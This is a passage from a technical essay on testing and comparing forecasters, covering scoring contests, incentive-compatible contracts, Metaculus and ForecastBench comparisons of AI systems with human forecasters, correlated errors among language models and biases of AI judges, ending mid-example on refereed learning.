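The contest designed by Frongillo and colleagues needs fewer questions because it accepts forecasts that are only nearly honest. It picks forecaster $i$ as the winner with a probability proportional to $e^{\eta F_i}$, where $F_i$ is the forecaster's total score and $\eta$ is a small number. If $\eta$ is 0.01, no single question changes anyone's chances much, and any forecast more than four percentage points from the forecaster's belief is a mistake whatever the others do.

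In theory, the number of questions required then grows with the number of forecasters no faster than if everyone were honest. In practice, the guarantee still requires many questions, for example if an organiser wants a 95% chance of picking, from 100 forecasters, one whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best.

| Contest | Questions that guarantee this |
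|---|---|
| Highest total score, if everyone is honest | 1,520 |
| Nearly honest random choice | 166,000 |
| One lottery for each question | 444,000 |

These figures come from worst-case bounds in Frongillo and colleagues, so a real contest might need far fewer. Still, they may help explain why organisers keep choosing the forecaster with the highest score. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no meaningful contest that has used either remedy, and they think one reason is that both pick the winner partly by chance.

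Their own proposal, WOMAC, uses no lottery and scores forecasters against an estimate of the true probability instead of the outcome. Suppose an event has a 5% chance and happens. A forecaster who said 6% takes a heavy penalty under the Brier score. WOMAC finds the other forecasters who did best on the rest of the questions and averages their forecasts for this event. It then measures how far the 6% is from that average. If the average is 4%, the penalty is close to zero.

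Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on data from two contests, one with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters and the other with 58 questions and 304 forecasters. Forecasters' WOMAC scores on some of the questions predicted their Brier scores on ten others better than their Brier scores on the first set did. Because the contests used ordinary scoring, the data don't show whether people would be more honest under WOMAC. There is a proof that honesty is an equilibrium when the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities, given some symmetry in the forecasters' errors, but not when the organiser uses an average of forecasts.

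WOMAC could rank forecasters very badly when one of them knows something that nobody else does, which is the case that interests a tester most. Suppose each event has a 90% or a 10% chance, one forecaster knows which, and hundreds of others always say 50%. If the average comes from the best 5% of a forecaster's peers, it will be 50% for the informed forecaster and very close to 50% for everyone else. The informed forecaster will be 40 points away from that average every time and come last. The product rule would put that forecaster first within a few weeks.

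### Letting forecasters decide whether to be tested

Barreras and Riascos do away with the prize. In their contract, described earlier, a forecaster who accepts receives the rival's squared error minus their own, plus a small bonus. If the true chance is $p$ and the rival says $q$, an informed forecaster who is honest expects to receive

$$(p-q)^2+\text{bonus}.$$

In the opening example, the informed forecaster says 70% and the rival says 99%. With a bonus of 3 cents, on a scale where the largest squared error costs a dollar, the informed forecaster loses 6 cents on a wet day and gains 52 cents on a dry day. They lose money 70% of the time, just as they lose the one-day contest, but gain 11.4 cents on average. The payment depends on the size of the difference between the errors, so the rival's exaggeration is expensive. If both forecasters accept, these differences cancel and the tester pays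 6 cents in total, whatever the weather.

The contract can work with a single outcome because the tester learns from the forecasters' decisions to accept or refuse it, which they make before anyone knows the outcome. Those decisions show what the forecasters believe about their own prospects, and the outcome only determines the payments. A likelihood test needs a long record because it uses the outcomes themselves as evidence.

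The contract therefore depends heavily on uninformed forecasters looking only at the worst case. Suppose the uninformed forecaster in the earlier example, who thinks the true chance is 30% or 70% and plans to say 50%, instead weighs how likely the rival is to be informed. An informed rival would cost them one cent on average, but an uninformed rival who also said 50% would leave them with the 3-cent bonus. They should accept the contract unless they think the rival is at least 75% likely to be informed.

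The limit on the bonus, 4 cents for this forecaster, depends on which probabilities the forecaster finds plausible. Barreras and Riascos suggest that the tester ask the forecaster for them. But an uninformed forecaster who understood this could answer 10% and 90%, which would raise the limit to 16 cents. If the tester then offered a bonus of 10 cents, the forecaster could forecast 50% and expect at least 6 cents, even against an informed rival.

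Neither forecaster has to be perfectly informed. Suppose one is sure that the chance is between 65% and 75%, and the other only that it is between 50% and 90%. Each minimizes their worst-case loss by naming the middle of their range, 70%, which could be wrong by 5 points for the first and 20 points for the second. Against a rival who might know the exact chance, the first therefore risks an average loss of a quarter of a cent and the second 4 cents. With a bonus of one cent, only the better informed forecaster accepts. To set the bonus, the tester has to know roughly how wide both ranges are, and the forecasters again have a reason to misreport them.

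### When nobody sees what the other choice would have done

An outcome can be used to score every forecaster, but when a tester compares people by their decisions, it shows only how the chosen option turned out. If a government rejects a project that the opposition supports, nobody finds out how the project would have gone. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether an observer can still work out which side is better informed. In the model, a decision-maker chooses an option each day and an adviser recommends one. One of them knows everything the other knows and more, but the observer sees only the result of the chosen option.

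If both forecasters choose the option they think best, the observer may be unable to tell which of them is better informed. In one of Babichenko's examples, a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 1 or 3, so the risky one is better when its chance of paying 3 is above 50%. The table describes two possible worlds. Each row covers a third of the days, and the last two columns give the better-informed forecaster's estimate of the chance that the risky option pays 3.

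| Decision-maker chooses | Adviser recommends | If the adviser knows more | If the decision-maker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% | 40% |
| Safe | Risky | 80% | 40% |
| Risky | Risky | 80% | 80% |

The two worlds differ only on days when the decision-maker plays safe, and on those days nobody sees how the risky option would have turned out. The public record is therefore the same in both, even though the adviser's dissent is justified in the first world and mistaken in the second.

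The observer can do better if both sides care only about winning the test. Babichenko considers scoring tests, which give each day a score based on both sides' choices and the day's result. The decision-maker wins if the average score is zero or higher, and the adviser wins if it is negative. With two options, one such test adds the day's result if the choices match and subtracts it if they differ. The decision-maker therefore tries to match the adviser, who tries to avoid a match.

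Suppose that each day one option pays 3 and the other pays 1, and that both sides know which is which. The decision-maker can make the average score zero by choosing the better option a quarter of the time. If the adviser recommends the better option, the average is

$$\tfrac14(3)-\tfrac34(1)=0,$$

and if the adviser recommends the worse one, it is $-\tfrac14(3)+\tfrac34(1)=0$. So the decision-maker wins the tie. But if only the adviser knows which option is better, the decision-maker can't adjust the odds to the day. If they toss a coin, the adviser recommends the worse option every day, and the score averages −1. No other strategy does better for the decision-maker.

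Babichenko proves that this test, suitably adjusted for more than two options, always finds the better informed forecaster in the long run if the two choose simultaneously. To allow for luck, the proposed rule names the adviser only if the total score over $T$ days is below $-T^{3/4}$. This margin is so wide that if the adviser gains an average of 0.1 points a day, the expected total takes 10,000 days to reach it.

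The test also leads to bad decisions. In the example, a decision-maker who knows which option pays 3 chooses it on only a quarter of days and earns an average of 1.5. If the better option paid 9, they would choose it a tenth of the time and earn 1.8. The adviser's recommendations are no use to the public either, because the adviser chooses them only to avoid a match.

Other scoring tests can reduce this loss but not remove it. With two options, no scoring test can both identify the better informed side and guarantee more than half of what the decision-maker could have earned by trying to do well, and choosing at random already guarantees half.

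Suppose a decision-maker must choose between a safe option and a risky one. A scoring test can identify the better informed side only if the decision-maker has to randomise, with odds that depend on how promising the risky option is. But those odds can't respond sharply to a small chance of a huge success. Say the safe option pays 100 and the risky one pays either 1 or a million. If the million is impossible, the decision-maker should play safe. If it has a 1% chance, the risky option is much better, because it is worth about 10,000 on average. The average score for taking the risk changes linearly with this chance, so raising the chance from 0% to 1% can hardly make the decision-maker more willing to take the risk. Taking the risk about 10% of the time in both cases yields only about a tenth of the achievable value when the million has a 1% chance, and taking it 90% of the time yields only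 about a tenth when the million is impossible. The best compromise is to take the risk half the time, which secures about half the achievable value in each case.

If one side chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring test works in general, even with two options and the same circumstances every day. When one option is safe and the other risky, whether a test works depends on who chooses first.

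There is a test that works if the adviser goes first. The score is zero when the decision-maker plays safe. When the decision-maker takes the risk, the score is how much worse the adviser's recommendation turned out than the alternative, and it is negative if the recommendation turned out better. A better informed decision-maker can then expose bad advice by taking the risky option, which lets everyone see the result. This test can also lead to bad decisions. If the adviser wrongly recommends the risky option, the decision-maker has to take it to prove the adviser wrong, and if the recommendation is right, the decision-maker does better in the test by playing safe.

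If the decision-maker goes first, no scoring test works even in this simple case. An adviser may know that playing safe was a mistake but can't prove it, because nobody will see how the risky option would have turned out. This order is more natural in politics, where the opposition usually responds to the government's decisions.

Babichenko offers several ways around these limits. If the two sides choose simultaneously, the observer can run the test only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which make up 1,000 of the first million days. On the other days, good results slightly raise the decision-maker's chance of winning, which gives a reason to choose well. This isn't a scoring test, because it treats some days differently from others, and the observer can set in advance the small probability of naming the wrong side. The two sides can also take turns making the decisions, and the observer can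 then compare their results.

The observer can also ask both sides to forecast the result of whatever option the decision-maker chooses. An adviser who has to forecast before the choice is made gives a forecast for each option, and the observer uses the one for the option chosen. The observer then compares both sides' forecasts with the same result, and the side with the smaller average squared error wins.

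## What contests between AI systems and human forecasters have found

In mid-2025, a team of professional human forecasters clearly beat a team of the best AI systems on the same questions. By the summer of 2026, the two teams were so close that the results could not show which was better. AI systems have also caught up with strong human forecasters in an open tournament and on the main research benchmark. But these contests measure different things, and in some of them the AI systems could read a human forecast before giving their own.

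### Professional teams against bot teams

Since 2024, the online forecasting platform Metaculus has run seasonal contests for bots, which are programs that typically gather news and prompt one or more language models for a forecast. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that 173 bots competed in the spring of 2026 on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

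The main comparison is between teams. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the bot team's score is

$$100\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}},$$

where $p_{\text{bots}}$ and $p_{\text{pros}}$ are the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. This is 100 times the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so on such questions the team with the better total is also the one the product rule would pick.

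*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for every season with a professional team. The last column below converts each average into probabilities.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant win for professionals? | If the bots gave the outcome 50%, the professionals gave it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 56% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No | 55% |
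| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 60% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 50.1% |

The comparison for the second quarter of 2025 used 93 questions. If all had been yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead on each would give odds of more than 100 million to 1 in favour of the professionals. The same calculation for the 99 questions of spring 2026 gives 3.4 to 1.

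The improvement between those two seasons is too large to attribute to chance. Metaculus gives 95% intervals of −28.63 to −11.41 for the earlier score and −4.87 to 2.37 for the later one, so the change is about four standard errors. Some of it could still come from the different questions each season. The intervals also imply that the gap between the teams varied much less from question to question in 2026 than in 2025. This could be because the bots had come to forecast more like professionals, or because the new questions left less room for disagreement.

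For summer 2026, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning that equal teams would differ by 0.26 points or more in either direction about 94% of the time by chance. This doesn't establish that the teams were equal, because the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is consistent with a true lead of about six points for either side. There is also no good evidence that the bots improved between spring and summer, since the p-value for that change is 0.784.

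The result also depends on which bots are on the team. Several of the best bots match a professional team when they pool their forecasts, but a team of all 274 bots would have lost to the professionals by 12.08 points in the summer, because the weaker bots make the median forecast less accurate. When forecasters were ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, and nine of the ten had done so in the spring.

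Metaculus compares scores and ranks in its spring analysis but does not report how often events happened within each forecast profile. Only 63 of the shared questions had a yes-or-no answer. A test with two teams and five intervals has 25 profiles, so each profile would have about 2.5 of these questions on average.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup. The spring 2026 Cup had about fifty questions, and people took the first two places, as Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a system from the company came third.

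AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, which ended in September. The winner was Mantic, a system from a London company of the same name. The news agency AFP noted that no AI had won the Cup before. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article written by an AI agent, reports a field of 676 people and about 60 questions. Its headline calls all 676 superforecasters, the usual name for people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, but the article says that only some of the entrants were professionals.

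The rankings changed a lot near the end. On 20 August, de Neufville listed Mantic fifth, 128 points behind another bot, with people second and third. Mantic had also finished behind all ten professionals when Metaculus ranked individuals on the 99 shared questions in the spring. Mantic may have improved since then, but with 60 questions and hundreds of entrants, the winner is often not the most accurate forecaster, as Aldous's simulations showed.

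The two AI systems' finishes at the top are stronger evidence about AI systems as a group than about Mantic. If 5% of the entrants had been bots of no special ability, the chance of bots taking both places would have been about 1 in 400. Part of their advantage may have come from answering more questions. If the Cup ranks entrants by total points, as the bot contest does, skipping questions hurts an entrant's ranking, and a bot can easily answer them all.

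The independence of the forecasts is harder to judge in the Cup than in the team contest. Metaculus normally displays a Community Prediction, which combines the forecasts people have made so far, and entrants who can see it can base their own forecasts on it. Incentives also differed. Bots could enter the Cup but not win its prizes (Metaculus, 2026), so people competing for a prize may have had a reason to exaggerate their forecasts that the bots lacked.

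### ForecastBench and the market price

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and software generates the rest from data such as economic statistics and share prices. In October 2025, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

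In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading AI system came from the company Cassi AI, and a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the data could not distinguish any of these systems from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions. The institute considers those a better test of judgment than the data questions, many of which reward looking up past figures.

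Cassi's system and the superforecasters never answered the same questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters gave their forecasts on a single date in July 2024, and Cassi's system answered questions set later. To compare them on platform questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that the superforecasters' median scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003 on the 57 platform questions from 2024 that have resolved, a margin of −0.0173. It puts Cassi's margin on the later questions at −0.0220.

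The ranking therefore compares two margins over the market, earned about two years apart. No question has a forecast from both the AI systems and the superforecasters, so there are no forecast profiles to check. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which could supply some. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that another single round would fix this flaw only temporarily.

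ForecastBench also gave all the superforecasters and AI systems in the main comparison a human forecast, the market price from ten days before their own forecasts were due. Dominus calculated what someone would score by submitting that price unchanged. The scores below run from 0 to 100. Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score on platform questions, August 2026 |
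|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models did little better than a constant forecast of 50% when they were not given the price, and even with it they did worse than a forecaster who simply copied it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested separately, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Others had singled out both before the analysis, so Dominus did not select them for their results.

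Comparing scores across dates also requires care. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The scale depends on how well the market did on all the questions so far, and the newer questions were harder.

Two analyses come close to a cross-calibration test. Dominus sorted 423,396 forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%, and found that the average entrant did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%. However, it sorted questions by the market's forecast alone, not by both forecasts, and it compared scores instead of checking how often the events happened.

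*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) tested whether leading models' forecasts contain information that the market price does not. If the market were cross-calibrated with respect to a model, someone who knew the price would learn nothing more from the model's forecast. Across 25 rounds, the models added almost no information, and larger models did not add more. The superforecasters, in their one round, added at least ten times as much as the models. This is hard to reconcile with the parity result, but that result concerns different entrants, specialised systems such as Cassi's, and in both cases the human estimate comes from one small set of questions.

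Good Judgment makes a related argument from a test that the *Financial Times* ran on US interest-rate decisions. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts in response to prominent news when the Federal Reserve itself had given no signal, and they turned out to be right. Good Judgment argues that an AI that relies on market trackers "will move when the market moves". In cross-calibration terms, this is a claim about one profile, the occasions when the market jumps and the superforecasters keep their forecasts roughly the same. One episode cannot show how often the superforecasters are right on such occasions.

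Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and asks how far that success extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions. An example is how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Conditional questions are harder to score because nobody finds out what would have happened if the election had gone the other way.

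### Hurricanes

Weather forecasts can be scored much faster. The US National Hurricane Center issues a new official forecast of a storm's position and strength every six hours, and anyone can measure its error a few days later. In the 2025 season, Google DeepMind's model predicted the storms' paths more accurately, on average, than the official forecasts did.

In this contest, the Center's forecasters could see the AI model's predictions through a partnership with Google DeepMind that began in June 2025. They could therefore have come close to the model's accuracy by copying its predictions, unless its latest run reached them too late. Their larger errors suggest that whatever they combined with those predictions made the track forecast worse on average.

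A ten-day storm produces about 20 five-day forecasts that can be checked against its actual position, but a model that correctly predicts one sharp turn gains an advantage on many of them. The number of storms is therefore a better guide than the number of forecasts to how much luck could matter.

An average error also doesn't show whether the official forecasters had information that the model lacked. The model and the official forecasters both give a position rather than a probability, so a tester would have to adapt the idea of a forecast profile. The tester could, for example, take all the occasions when the model put a storm well to the east of the official forecast. If the official forecasters had made full use of the model, the storms would end up east of the official position about as far and as often as west of it. The tester could then reverse the roles to check the model's errors.

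### What a tie leaves unknown

Two forecasters can have the same average score even if they know different things. Suppose that half the questions in a contest are about politics and half about economics, and that each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance, equally often. The professionals forecast the true chance of each political event and 50% for every economic one. The AI does the reverse. Each has an expected Brier score of 0.09 on the topic it forecasts correctly and 0.25 on the other, so both average 0.17. The product rule doesn't favour either of them in the long run.

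| Professionals say | AI says | Share of questions | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 90% | 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 10% |

Now suppose that the AI, like the professionals, knows only the political chances. Both sides still score 0.17 on average, but their forecasts are identical, and the AI adds nothing to what the professionals know. Cross-calibration distinguishes the two cases, because both sides pass when their forecasts are identical but fail when their knowledge differs, as in the earlier example with two coins. When their knowledge differs, someone who reads both sets of forecasts can lower the expected score to 0.09.

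With gaps this large, 100 questions would be enough. Each profile would contain about 25 questions. For a forecast of 40–60% to match the results, the event would have to happen on 15 or fewer of those 25 occasions. If the event has a 90% chance each time, the probability of that is less than 1 in 10,000. Real forecasters usually disagree by much less.

It is tempting to use a quicker check, which is to average the two forecasts and see whether the score improves. In the first case it does, from 0.17 to 0.13. But for two forecasts $a$ and $b$ and an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1,

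$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-y\right)^2=\frac{(a-y)^2+(b-y)^2}{2}-\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}.$$

The gain from averaging depends only on how far apart the forecasts are, not on the outcomes. If two people who know nothing about a series of fair coin tosses forecast 70% and 30% every time, averaging their forecasts also improves their average score by 0.04. To find out whether a disagreement reflects knowledge, the tester has to check the outcomes when the forecasters disagreed.

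The two teams may have had different strengths in the spring 2026 contest. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on numerical questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

Some of the data needed for a better check is already public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts from the AI companies Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community. The expert forecasts cover only six main events, and the forecasts were made on different dates, so two of them may differ because of news that arrived in between.

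## Whether AI forecasters can be used to check one another

AI forecasters can expose one another's errors only where their forecasts differ and the outcome eventually becomes known. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and many can look up the same market price before they answer, so their forecasts may differ less than a tester would like. The theorems about joint testing assume four conditions, each of which AI forecasters meet only in part: at least one forecaster is informed, all forecasters announce at the same time, the uninformed ones don't coordinate, and the outcomes become known.

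### Whether any of them is informed

The theorems assume that an informed forecaster knows the true probability of each event. Nobody can confirm that an AI does, but a tester can check whether it knows anything that a good public estimate leaves out. The evidence from *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI agents with prediction markets, is discouraging. Every model scored worse than the market price, and without fresh evidence to read, none beat a constant forecast of 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 was very overconfident about events it considered unlikely. Those it gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time.

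A more sensitive check is to mix the AI's forecast with the price. Suppose the price $p$ is already the best estimate for someone who has seen both numbers, and the AI's forecast is $a$. Moving a fraction $w$ of the way from $p$ to $a$ then raises the expected Brier score by

$$w^2\,E\bigl[(a-p)^2\bigr].$$

Luck aside, a mixture of a forecast and the market price can beat the price alone only if the price leaves out some information or is poorly calibrated. In *ForecastGym*, even mixtures weighted towards the market did worse than the market. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the system did slightly worse than the price, but the two combined did better than the price alone.

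Differences between the systems may explain the results. Bridgewater's runs several agents on each question, uses another to investigate their disagreements, and then moves the forecast away from 50% to correct for excessive caution. Part of its success might also come from testing on past questions, since a search can accidentally turn up the answer. Alur and colleagues screened for this and also ran a small live test, in which the system was competitive with the market. Some specialised systems may therefore capture a little information that the market lacks, but this still falls far short of giving the true probabilities.

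### Seeing a rival's forecast first

If one forecaster can see another's forecast before answering, its good score no longer shows independent knowledge. On ForecastBench, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The forecasts matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

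The product rule could hardly distinguish such a copier from a rival who worked out the same probabilities independently. If the price is right and close to 50%, and the copier misses it by half a percentage point each time, it would take about 92,000 questions on average for the odds against the copier to reach 100 to 1.

Removing the price from the instructions isn't enough if the AI can search the web. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many test questions come from sites where people have long been forecasting. On one such site, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. An AI that finds their forecasts in its training data or through a search can match the human forecasters by copying them.

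Agreement with a price doesn't prove copying, as Dominus stresses. An AI that reached a good forecast by itself would also end up near a good price. A tester could check for copying by showing the AI a false price on some questions and seeing whether its forecasts move towards that price.

Sealed forecasts with a common deadline prevent the simplest kind of copying. In the bot tournament that Metaculus (2024) describes, each question stayed open for 24 hours and only the final forecast counted. The short window also limited how much a bot could gain by waiting for news.

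Sealing an AI's forecast keeps it secret only if nobody else can reproduce it. When a rival uses a public model, anyone can put the same question to that model and learn roughly what the rival will forecast. An uninformed AI could then work out its rivals' strategies, which Feinberg and Stewart showed is enough to pass their ordinary test. The tester can make this harder by keeping the other entrants' identities, instructions and sources secret.

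Sealing can't hide a public price, but the tester can treat the price as another forecaster and look at what happens when an AI's forecast differs from it. The price has to come from the right date. For models that cannot search, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) uses the last price before the month their training data ended, because the closing price reflects news the models never saw.

### How often models make the same mistakes

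Feinberg and Stewart's rule against coordination requires only that forecasters make their random choices separately. AI systems usually satisfy it, since each run of a language model makes its own random draws. But models that satisfy the rule can still agree because they learned from much the same text.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice exam questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

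Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent test-takers would choose the same ones more often than chance. But that can't easily explain why models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, or why more accurate models did too, even when they shared neither company nor architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 82% of the questions. If the actual figure is 91%, their similarity is

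$$\frac{0.91-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.5,$$

where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

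Shared mistakes are harder to measure in forecasts than in exam questions, which have settled answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors correlated with one another at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Spiro concludes that the three models work as a single forecaster with some noise added.

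The correlation between two forecasters' errors overstates how much their mistakes are shared, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two people forecast fair coin tosses, and each independently says 40% or 60% at random. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.96. Spiro's figures imply that GPT-4o's forecasts differed from Claude's by about 25 percentage points (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large gaps), so a tester has plenty of disagreement to examine. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared mistake than the correlation.

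Newer models seem to disagree less, at least on some subjects. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging the seven forecasts improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. That gain equals the models' average squared distance from their mean forecast, so a typical probability for a win, draw or loss was about four percentage points from that mean. The agreement could reflect shared knowledge as well as shared error, but either way 104 matches are too few to distinguish forecasts this similar.

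Some models' forecasts still differ from the others'. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the forecasting company Mantic, compared five models on 113 yes-or-no questions. GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then searched for the best combination of five forecasts, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best score by 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions and gave no confidence intervals, so the exact figures are uncertain.

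Nobody has separated the causes of this similarity. Spiro suggests common training text, similar architectures and similar training on human ratings. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes it to training with human preferences. In its simulated markets, mostly with agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, all ten agents were often right or wrong together. If their errors had been independent, at the same rate of 44%, all ten would have been wrong on only about one question in 3,700. The agents also saw the current market price before they traded, which may have made their forecasts more similar.

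### What shared errors hide

An error that two models share may still show in the outcomes. Suppose again that half the events have a 70% chance and half have a 30% chance, and that two models always give the same forecast.

| Both models forecast | Product rule | Cross-calibration with five intervals | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | Tie | Both fail | 0.41 |
| 50% every time | Tie | Both pass | 0.25 |
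| The true 70% or 30% | Tie | Both pass | 0.21 |

The product rule can't help when two forecasters give identical forecasts. If both give a 90% chance to events that happen only half the time, cross-calibration reveals the error, as would an ordinary calibration test. Spiro found that all three models tend to overestimate the chance of a yes, which is a bias of this sort.

Shared ignorance is harder to detect. The models that always forecast 50% pass the test, as did the two earlier forecasters who had not seen the hidden coins. The models' Brier score of 0.25 reveals this ignorance only if the tester knows that 0.21 was possible. The models can pass this way without planning to, since their training data may lack the relevant fact.

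If the models agree on most questions, the tester can compare them only on the few where they differ. If their forecasts fall in the same interval on 95% of 1,000 questions, only 50 remain, and those may be split among several forecast profiles.

The tester can encourage disagreement by giving each forecaster different material to read. According to a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), agents given different evidence avoid herding and revise their forecasts more substantially than agents given the same evidence. The survey recommends that evaluators of a group of AI forecasters report how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps.

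### Outcomes that arrive too early or never

Many researchers avoid a long wait for results by testing AI forecasters on past questions and restricting the forecasters' searches to pages from before the event. The date filters are unreliable. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the pandemic. In *ForecastGym*, Gemini had a Brier score of 0.137 with filtered results from one search service and 0.080 with another. Both scores were far better than any model, or the market itself, achieved on live evidence.

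The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an AI tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no from the date and the fact that the questions have already resolved.

Such leaks undermine the comparison as well as the individual scores. A forecaster who has seen the outcome will beat an informed one under the product rule and, as in the private radar example, can make the informed forecaster fail cross-calibration. Live questions avoid this problem but take longer to score.

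When the outcome won't be known in time, developers often ask another AI to judge the answers. The judge's own answers, including its wrong ones, then replace the truth as the standard. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too, and underrated more accurate models, because they rejected right answers they didn't know.

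Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, marked with an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favoured models with mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

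### Refereed learning

Some questions have a definite answer that is expensive to check. For instance, finding out how two proteins interact may take a laboratory experiment. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) shows how a tester can choose the better of two models on such questions while checking the correct answer at most once.

The tester can see the models' answers but not how they produce them. Two helpers, called provers, have far more computing power than the tester and can find the true answers. At least one prover is honest, but the tester doesn't know which.

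In a small example, the two models disagree on 300 of 1,024 equally likely yes-or-no questions. The protocol has four steps.

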